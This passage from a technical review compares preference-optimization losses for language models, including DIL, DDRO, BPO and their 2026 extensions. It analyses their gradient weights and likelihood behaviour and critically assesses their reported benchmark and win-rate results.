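| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta(f_w - f_l))$ | same | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The DPO weights are small, but optimizers such as Adam largely cancel an overall scale, so what matters is the weights' relative size, both within a pair and across pairs.

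DPO's two weights are always equal and depend only on the gap between the log-ratios. The gap is 1 in both columns, so DPO gives the same weights to a pair whose chosen response has gained probability and a pair whose responses have both collapsed in probability. Under all three DIL losses, the weight on a rejected response shrinks as that response becomes rare.

The three losses weight chosen responses differently. LSIF gives the most weight to responses that have already gained the most probability, with a weight of 20 at $f_w = 3$ and no upper limit. A chosen response that has lost probability gets little weight, only 0.14 at $f_w = -2$. BCE gives more weight to chosen responses that have lost probability, and its weights never exceed one. For training on raw sequence ratios, BCE looks like a safer default than LSIF, though the DIL paper chose LSIF.

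Two responses to the same prompt tend to share wording and structure, so an update that lowers one usually lowers the other too. Chen and colleagues put this into an equation. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the two weights, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Under very small steps, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

$$d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w, s_l\rangle.$$

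The first term is the intended push. The second is the drag from lowering the rejected response, and it is positive whenever the gradients point in similar directions. A matching equation holds for the rejected response. If $\rho > 0$ is the cosine similarity of the gradients, the two equations together say that the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

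Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. With a similarity of 0.8 and a rejected gradient 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, it runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio of weights is always 1, so the chosen response loses probability. The DIL losses also start at a ratio of 1, so the chosen response loses probability at first, but UKL's ratio enters the band once the rejected log-ratio drops below −0.18.

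LSIF can overshoot. At the first point in the table, its ratio is about 4.5, and the push on the chosen response would also raise the probability of the rejected one. This corrects itself, because the weight against the rejected response recovers as its probability rises. Length normalization mostly disables this mechanism. For two 200-token responses, UKL would reach the band only once the rejected response's log-ratio had fallen to about −0.18 per token, or −36 in total.

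Chen and colleagues also propose reward calibration, which rescales the two weights during training to bring their ratio into the band. It can be added to an existing loss, such as DPO.

A trainer should log the averages of the log-ratios $f_w$ and $f_l$ separately, because the gap between them can widen while both responses become less likely. With LSIF, it also makes sense to track the largest chosen ratio in each batch, the share of chosen responses with negative log-ratios, and any rejected response whose log-ratio has turned positive, because its weight grows as $e^{2f_l}$. If both responses lose probability, that probability goes to text outside the dataset. Someone has to read samples from the model to find out what that text is, because metrics computed from the pairs don't cover it.

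### DDRO and the reference as a mixture

The weak point in the DIL derivation was its use of rejected responses as reference samples. Two related methods from 2025 avoid it in different ways, and they end up with different targets:

| Method | Ratio it fits | Role of the rejected response | Probability of A in the A/B example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIL | chosen to reference | stand-in for a reference sample | 75% to 80% |
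| DDRO | unpreferred to preferred | sample of unpreferred responses | 65% |
| BPO | odds of the opposite preference | other side of the comparison | 80% at $\beta = 1$, almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$ |

Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki presented at ICML 2025, treats the reference policy as a mixture of a preferred distribution $\pi^+$ and an unpreferred one $\pi^-$:

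$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,\pi^+ + (1-t)\,\pi^-.$$

The number $t$ is the share of responses that people prefer. The aim is $\pi_\theta = \pi^+$. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^+$ in the mixture fixes what $\pi^-$ would have to be, so every policy implies an estimate of the ratio $\pi^-/\pi^+$:

$$g_\theta = \frac{1}{1-t}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

DDRO fits this estimate by minimizing a Bregman divergence, treating chosen responses as samples from $\pi^+$ and rejected ones as samples from $\pi^-$. In the A/B example, $t$ is one half, so a policy that produces A 65% of the time implies a ratio of 2 × 0.5/0.65 − 1 = 0.54 for A, which matches the true ratio of 35/65.

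The method needs only a set of good responses and a set of bad ones, not pairs, but it assumes that $t$ is the same for every prompt. With pairs drawn from the reference policy, $t$ is always one half. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the assumption probably fails, since responses to easy prompts get more approval than responses to hard ones. The right value of $t$ also depends on how the dataset was built. Higuchi and Suzuki ran one set of experiments on a version of UltraFeedback that takes the best of four responses as chosen and a random other one as rejected, for which the matching $t$ is one quarter.

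DDRO's main theoretical result is consistency. As the data grow, the learned policy converges to $\pi^+$ if the model can represent it, with no assumption about how people compare answers. DPO has no such guarantee when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. But $\pi^+$ is a modest target. It is the distribution of chosen responses, and since $\pi^-$ cannot be negative, the mixture caps it at $\pi_{\text{ref}}/t$. When $t$ is one half, this is the same doubling limit as before.

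The error bound in the proof is too loose to show how reliable the method is at realistic data sizes, because it divides by the square of the smallest probability that $\pi^+$ gives to any response it can produce. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, which puts a factor of $10^{120}$ into the bound. The theorem also covers only the plain loss. Higuchi and Suzuki trained with an added KL penalty against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. They also added a function that clips large loss values, because gradients spiked in early runs.

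The weights that Chen and colleagues derive for DDRO may be one source of such spikes. With $t = 1/2$, as in their formula, a rejected response with ratio $r$ has weight $r/(2-r)$. This weight is 1 at the start, 19 at a ratio of 1.9 and 199 at 1.99, and the loss is undefined beyond 2. A 200-token response reaches a ratio of 2 if its log-probability rises by just 0.0035 per token. Takahashi and colleagues designed their later method to address this instability. It uses a relative density ratio, whose denominator is the mixture, so the true value cannot exceed $1/t$.

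### BPO and the choice of curve

Bregman preference optimization (BPO), by Kim and colleagues, keeps the pairs and keeps $\beta$. It fits the odds that the comparison would have gone the other way. The policy's version of those odds is

$$R_\theta = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big),$$

and the loss for a convex function $h$ is

$$L_{\text{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta^{-1})\big].$$

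Swapping winner and loser turns $R_\theta$ into its reciprocal, and the data contain comparisons in which each response wins, so the true odds do not appear. Choosing the logistic $h$ gives $\log(1+R_\theta)$, the DPO loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that every valid $h$ in BPO leads to the same optimal policy as DPO, if the model is flexible enough. In DIL on real pairs, by contrast, each loss has its own optimum. The choice of $h$ in BPO affects only how training reaches the optimal policy, by giving some pairs more weight than others. LSIF-style BPO, for instance, starts with gradients eight times as large as DPO's, and Kim and colleagues warn that such differences make it necessary to retune the learning rate and batch size.

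Their preferred curve, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), matches DPO's gradient at the start of training and has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how the weight on each pair changes after that. When the policy already separates a pair well, with $R_\theta = 0.1$, DPO's weight on it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09, while SBA's weight with $\lambda = 0.5$ has risen to 0.8. SBA therefore weights confident pairs more heavily than unresolved ones, which could help if many of the unresolved pairs are mislabelled but could hurt if they are merely hard.

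BPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it always gives the chosen and rejected responses equal weight, as DPO does, and still tends to lower the chosen response's likelihood. The formula therefore does not support Chen and colleagues' grouping of BPO with DIL and DDRO as losses that tend to avoid this.

SimPO, IPO and KTO are better-known alternatives that are also related to DIL. SimPO drops the reference policy, compares average log-probabilities per token and requires a minimum margin between them. It therefore has no density ratio to estimate, although Kim and colleagues show how to apply BPO on top of it. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss with a fixed target gap, so the optimum is finite even for a pair that appears only once in the data. KTO scores single responses labelled good or bad, using a model of how people weigh gains and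 losses, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) interprets it as estimating the total variation distance between preferred and rejected responses.

That last paper interprets binary classifier optimization (BCO) the same way, but with a different divergence. Higuchi and Suzuki write the BCO loss with a shift $\delta$, and setting $\delta$ to zero gives exactly the BCE version of DIL. So at least one DIL loss already had a close relative from 2024, derived as a classifier between good and bad responses. Given what rejected responses are, that derivation describes the loss better than imitation does.

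### Safety labels, turns and tokens

Work in 2026 has mostly extended ratio matching to new kinds of supervision. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) adds safety. Its data rank the two responses by helpfulness and label each as safe or unsafe, and a penalty $C$ is subtracted from the reward of an unsafe response. In BPO's terms, this multiplies $R_\theta$ by $e^{C}$ when only the rejected response is unsafe and by $e^{-C}$ when only the chosen one is. If A in the running example were unsafe and B safe, a penalty of 5 at $\beta = 1$ would cut A's share from 80% to under 3%. With the logistic curve, BSO becomes SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin had been a heuristic.

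A large $C$ makes training numerically unstable, so in practice BSO edits the data. It swaps the labels when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and it drops pairs in which both are unsafe. The safe response is then preferred in every mixed pair, and the optimum gives unsafe responses zero probability for any value of $C$. The penalty left in the loss controls only how strongly and how long training pushes probability away from unsafe responses. It still needs tuning. On a model with half a billion parameters, the best value was 30, and 40 was too high.

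Zhao and colleagues extend DIL to agents that act over many turns. They raise each turn's probability ratio to a power, using a larger power for turns where the reference policy was unsure, so that training concentrates on the steps the agent has not yet learned. They use UKL instead of the default LSIF. As with length normalization, the result is no longer the density ratio. To get a usable loss, they also assume that the ideal policy takes each action in a chosen trajectory with probability close to one, so the agent learns to imitate a single sequence of actions instead of a distribution.

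In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduce token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which compares the $t$-th token of the chosen response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one. The partition function cancels in DPO but not in TBPO, because the two tokens follow different text, so TBPO needs a correction factor at each position. One variant trains a small extra network to predict this factor. The other rewrites the factor in terms of KL divergences between the reference and the trained policy and estimates those directly.

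This avoids the explosion that makes length normalization necessary, since the ratio for one token usually stays near one, and it is a true ratio of next-token probabilities. But it makes the strong assumption that each token of the better response beats the token at the same position in the worse one. Nothing guarantees this, because annotators judged whole responses. The loss also stops at the end of the shorter response, so if a 300-token answer beats a 200-token one, its last 100 tokens contribute nothing to training.

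## What the experiments show

Xiao and colleagues tested DIL in two settings. In the first, they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and scored them on six benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MUSR (reasoning over long stories), ARC (school science), MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K. In the second, they trained the smaller Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on chatbot dialogues (Anthropic-HH), and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with others.

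According to the abstract, DIL outperforms existing methods. On Llama it leads on all six benchmarks, but sometimes only slightly. On GSM8K it scores 48.98%, against 48.82% for SLiC. SLiC is a method that pushes the two responses in a pair apart only until the gap reaches a set margin. DIL's lead amounts to two of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points.

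On Mistral, DIL leads on four of the six benchmarks. GSM8K is one of the two exceptions, where DIL scores 32.19%, behind KTO (36.58%), SLiC (33.74%) and CPO (33.06%), which drops DPO's reference policy and adds an SFT term. KTO's lead of 4.4 points is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is harder to attribute to chance than DIL's lead over SLiC on Llama. Xiao and colleagues also mention a 7.27% gain on MUSR in the text, but that figure does not follow from their tables.

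The DIL paper reports no repeated training runs and no error bars. The gaps between methods are so small that a second run with a different random seed could easily change their ranking.

### The same losses in another group's hands

Chen and colleagues included two DIL losses among the baselines for their reward calibration method, and they used the same six benchmarks. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains small matrices added to it. These are the average scores without calibration:

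| Loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 44.80 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 45.52 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 45.30 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 45.25 |
| DIL, BCE | 36.39 | 43.72 |
| DIL, LSIF | 36.23 | 45.12 |

Chen and colleagues give standard errors for each benchmark. If those errors are independent, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 or 0.8 points, so most of the methods in the table are effectively tied. On Mistral, the BCE version of DIL beats SimPO by 0.03 points. DIL's GSM8K deficit against CPO also disappears on Mistral, where the LSIF version scores 37.53% and CPO scores 36.39%.

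DPO's result on Mistral looks like a disaster, but I would not count it in DIL's favour.

The DPO model's scores on MMLU-Pro (11.66%), BBH (29.12%) and ARC (22.70%) are identical to those of the DDRO model, which had plainly broken down, scoring zero on both MATH and GSM8K. But the DPO model scored a normal 37.60% on GSM8K, which a broken model could hardly do. A fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely as a failure of DPO.

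A low learning rate may also explain the near-ties. Chen and colleagues used $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral and $10^{-4}$ for Pythia-2.8B, although both runs trained only added matrices. At the lower rate, the Mistral models may have barely moved from their common starting point.

On Qwen, the BCE loss comes last, mostly because it scores 41.33% on MMLU-Pro while every other loss scores above 44%. The standard error on that benchmark is only 0.45 points, so the low score reflects a real problem in this run. Calibration brought the score back up to 44.77%. This result doesn't support the idea that BCE's bounded weights make it the safer choice. Neither LSIF nor BCE is consistently better across these two models.

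### Beating the examples

The GPT-4 comparisons bear more directly on whether DIL imitates anything. Pythia trained with DIL won as follows:

| Opponent | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 75.47% | 73.32% |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 60.25% | 65.02% |

CPO was the runner-up.

A model that perfectly imitated the chosen responses would beat them half the time, because its answers and the dataset's would be draws from the same distribution. Even a judge biased towards long or polished answers would favour neither side on average. A win rate of 60% to 65% therefore can't come from imitation alone.

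DIL's wins over the SFT model are weaker evidence. That model had already trained on the chosen responses, but small models copy imperfectly. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, and GPT-4 favoured their model's responses over the preferred ones only 33.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, a perfect imitator would beat their model 66.5% of the time. If the SFT model in the DIL paper was about as good, most of DIL's 73% win rate could come from better copying.

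One defense of the imitation account is that a model could learn the distribution of chosen responses exactly and still beat them if it is sampled at a low temperature, which sharpens its probabilities. A temperature of 0.25 raises the odds between two single-token responses to the fourth power. A perfect imitator in the A/B example, which gives A 65%, would then produce A 92% of the time and beat the chosen responses in 58% of comparisons (counting identical responses as half a win). Kim and colleagues found that lower temperatures raised win rates on TL;DR for all the losses they compared.

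The other reply is mode-seeking, in which a model too small to reproduce the whole chosen distribution might concentrate on its common, good answers and leave out the bad ones. This should make the output less varied. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, DPO's responses had lower entropy than SFT's (2.80 versus 3.51) and a higher win rate against the preferred responses (48.5% versus 33.5%). A variant of DPO with a forward KL penalty kept the entropy at 3.35, but its win rate was only 34.5%. A higher win rate did not always come with lower entropy, though. Their SBA loss had higher entropy than DPO, at 3.01, and a higher win rate, at 57%.

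Mode-seeking is a strained defence of DIL in particular, since none of its losses is a reverse KL. A simpler explanation is that using rejected responses as reference samples moves the optimum past the chosen distribution. In the A/B example, LSIF gives A a probability of 80%, which is enough to beat the chosen responses 54.5% of the time. Without pairs of identical responses, it gives A 100% and the win rate rises to 60.5%, the highest any policy can achieve there. The example can't show how much of Pythia's advantage comes from this shift, but the effect is in the right direction. Pooling the chosen and rejected responses in the second term removed the shift in the A/B example, so training the same model that way would test the explanation.

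### How far to trust a win rate

DPO itself makes a useful yardstick, because so many papers run it. Its win rate against chosen or reference responses varies enormously:

| Experiment | Model | Task | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic-HH | 59.35% |
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic-HH | 48.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-J | TL;DR | 47.0% |
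| Swamy and colleagues | 1.4-billion-parameter model | TL;DR | 49.7% |

The first two rows use the same base model, dataset and loss, and GPT-4 judged both. Their results still differ by almost 11 points, about twice DIL's lead over DPO in the DIL paper (65.02% against 59.35%). The SFT stage, the temperature, the judge's version and instructions, or the choice of test prompts could all contribute. A gap this large makes comparisons between DIL's 65% and results from other papers unreliable.

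Kim and colleagues also tested a pairwise loss built on the LSIF curve, which had a 50.5% win rate against the preferred responses. This is a BPO loss, so the result shows little about DIL's LSIF except that the curve alone did not produce a large gain over DPO. All the win rates in their table are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 comparisons. With a sample of that size, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the two-point gain over DPO is very weak evidence of an improvement.

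The ranking of methods also changes with the test. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Kim and colleagues list scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the baselines taken from earlier papers. SimPO scores 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, but CPO and KTO score only 34.1% each and SLiC 33.9%. The three methods far below DPO here include the runner-up in the DIL paper's win-rate tests and two of the methods that beat DIL on GSM8K with Mistral.

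The DIL paper has no results on AlpacaEval 2 or on Arena-Hard, a similar test with 500 harder prompts. This gap matters because training on UltraFeedback teaches a model which answers raters like, and five or six scores on exam-style questions cannot establish whether people would like the trained model's answers better. GPT-4 judged open-ended answers in the Pythia experiments, but those used a much smaller model and narrower tasks. Xiao and colleagues also did not test any model above 8 billion parameters.

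The experiments also lack an online RLHF baseline. The baselines all learn from fixed pairs, so the results cannot show whether direct imitation matches what reinforcement learning achieves by scoring fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues gained 6.4 points by moving DPO online, which is more than DIL's lead over DPO on Anthropic-HH, though the setups differ.

### The likelihood curves

Xiao and colleagues plot the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses during training to show that DIL preserves the likelihood of chosen responses better than DPO does. They write in the figure's caption that this likelihood declines least under DIL, but in the text they write that DIL prevents the decline.

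Chen and colleagues' curves for DPO and the BCE version of DIL on Mistral-7B support at least the caption. Both losses widened the gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods, but DIL lowered the rejected likelihood without lowering the chosen one the way DPO did. DIL's ratio of weights stayed near the middle of the disentanglement band, which left some room for batch-to-batch noise. CPO's ratio was often at or above the band's upper edge, and both likelihoods rose.

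Treating the responses separately does not guarantee this behaviour. DDRO also treats them separately, but on Pythia-2.8B it could leave the band and fail to preserve the likelihood of the chosen responses.

Reward calibration provides another check, since it should help most where the weights are badly balanced. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with and without it and used DeepSeek V3.2 to judge answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. Against their uncalibrated versions, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56%, and the calibrated BCE version of DIL had a win rate of only 51.43%. This suggests that BCE already has roughly the right balance on that model.

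It is less clear whether better likelihood curves lead to better answers. On Mistral, CPO and DIL changed the likelihoods in different ways, but their benchmark averages were within about half a point of each other.

### Does the loss matter much?

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats the others, and unequal tuning may be part of the reason. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods with the same two-stage procedure and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. They did not include DIL, but they sorted the methods by a property that separates DIL from DPO, so their comparison is still relevant.

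Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) were pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO, an earlier method from Xiao's group) were pointwise, meaning they push each response up or down separately. DIL's losses are also pointwise.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR, seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries more than 90% of the time, and the eighth, ASFT, beat them 87.2% of the time. DPO's win rate was 91.2%, far above its 47% to 50% in the other TL;DR experiments, which is another reason to distrust comparisons across papers. Training the same model on UltraFeedback also showed no clear separation between the methods.

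With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard. The pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. The same was true with Mistral-7B on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. If the rankings were random, all four pairwise methods would come out on top in a given comparison once in 70 times, or 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight.

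Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses use model capacity to keep adjusting the average score for each prompt, leaving less for correcting pairs the model still ranks wrongly. If both log-ratios for a prompt rise by the same amount, a pointwise loss changes but DPO's loss does not. The effect would appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and cannot fix the difficult pairs on a very hard one. Toy experiments and an analysis of real data agree with this explanation, but the researchers limit it to training on fixed pairs.

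This is in some tension with Chen and colleagues' case for separate treatment, but they mostly scored exam-style questions, where their methods nearly tied, while the pairwise advantage appeared on open-ended chat. For chat, the evidence from Gorbatovski and colleagues deserves more weight because they tuned each method separately and tested two model families of suitable size. It gives some reason to expect DIL to perform worse than a well-tuned DPO on chat, though only a direct test could settle that.

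ASFT is the most similar method to DIL in the comparison. With $\beta = 1$, its loss is DIL's BCE loss with each response's log-odds, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, in place of the log-ratio to the reference. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score with the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 8.27 points. These gains are much larger than most of the differences between methods. Putting GSIL's $\beta$ back into DIL would take one extra line of code, and a sweep over its values would show whether removing it hurts performance.
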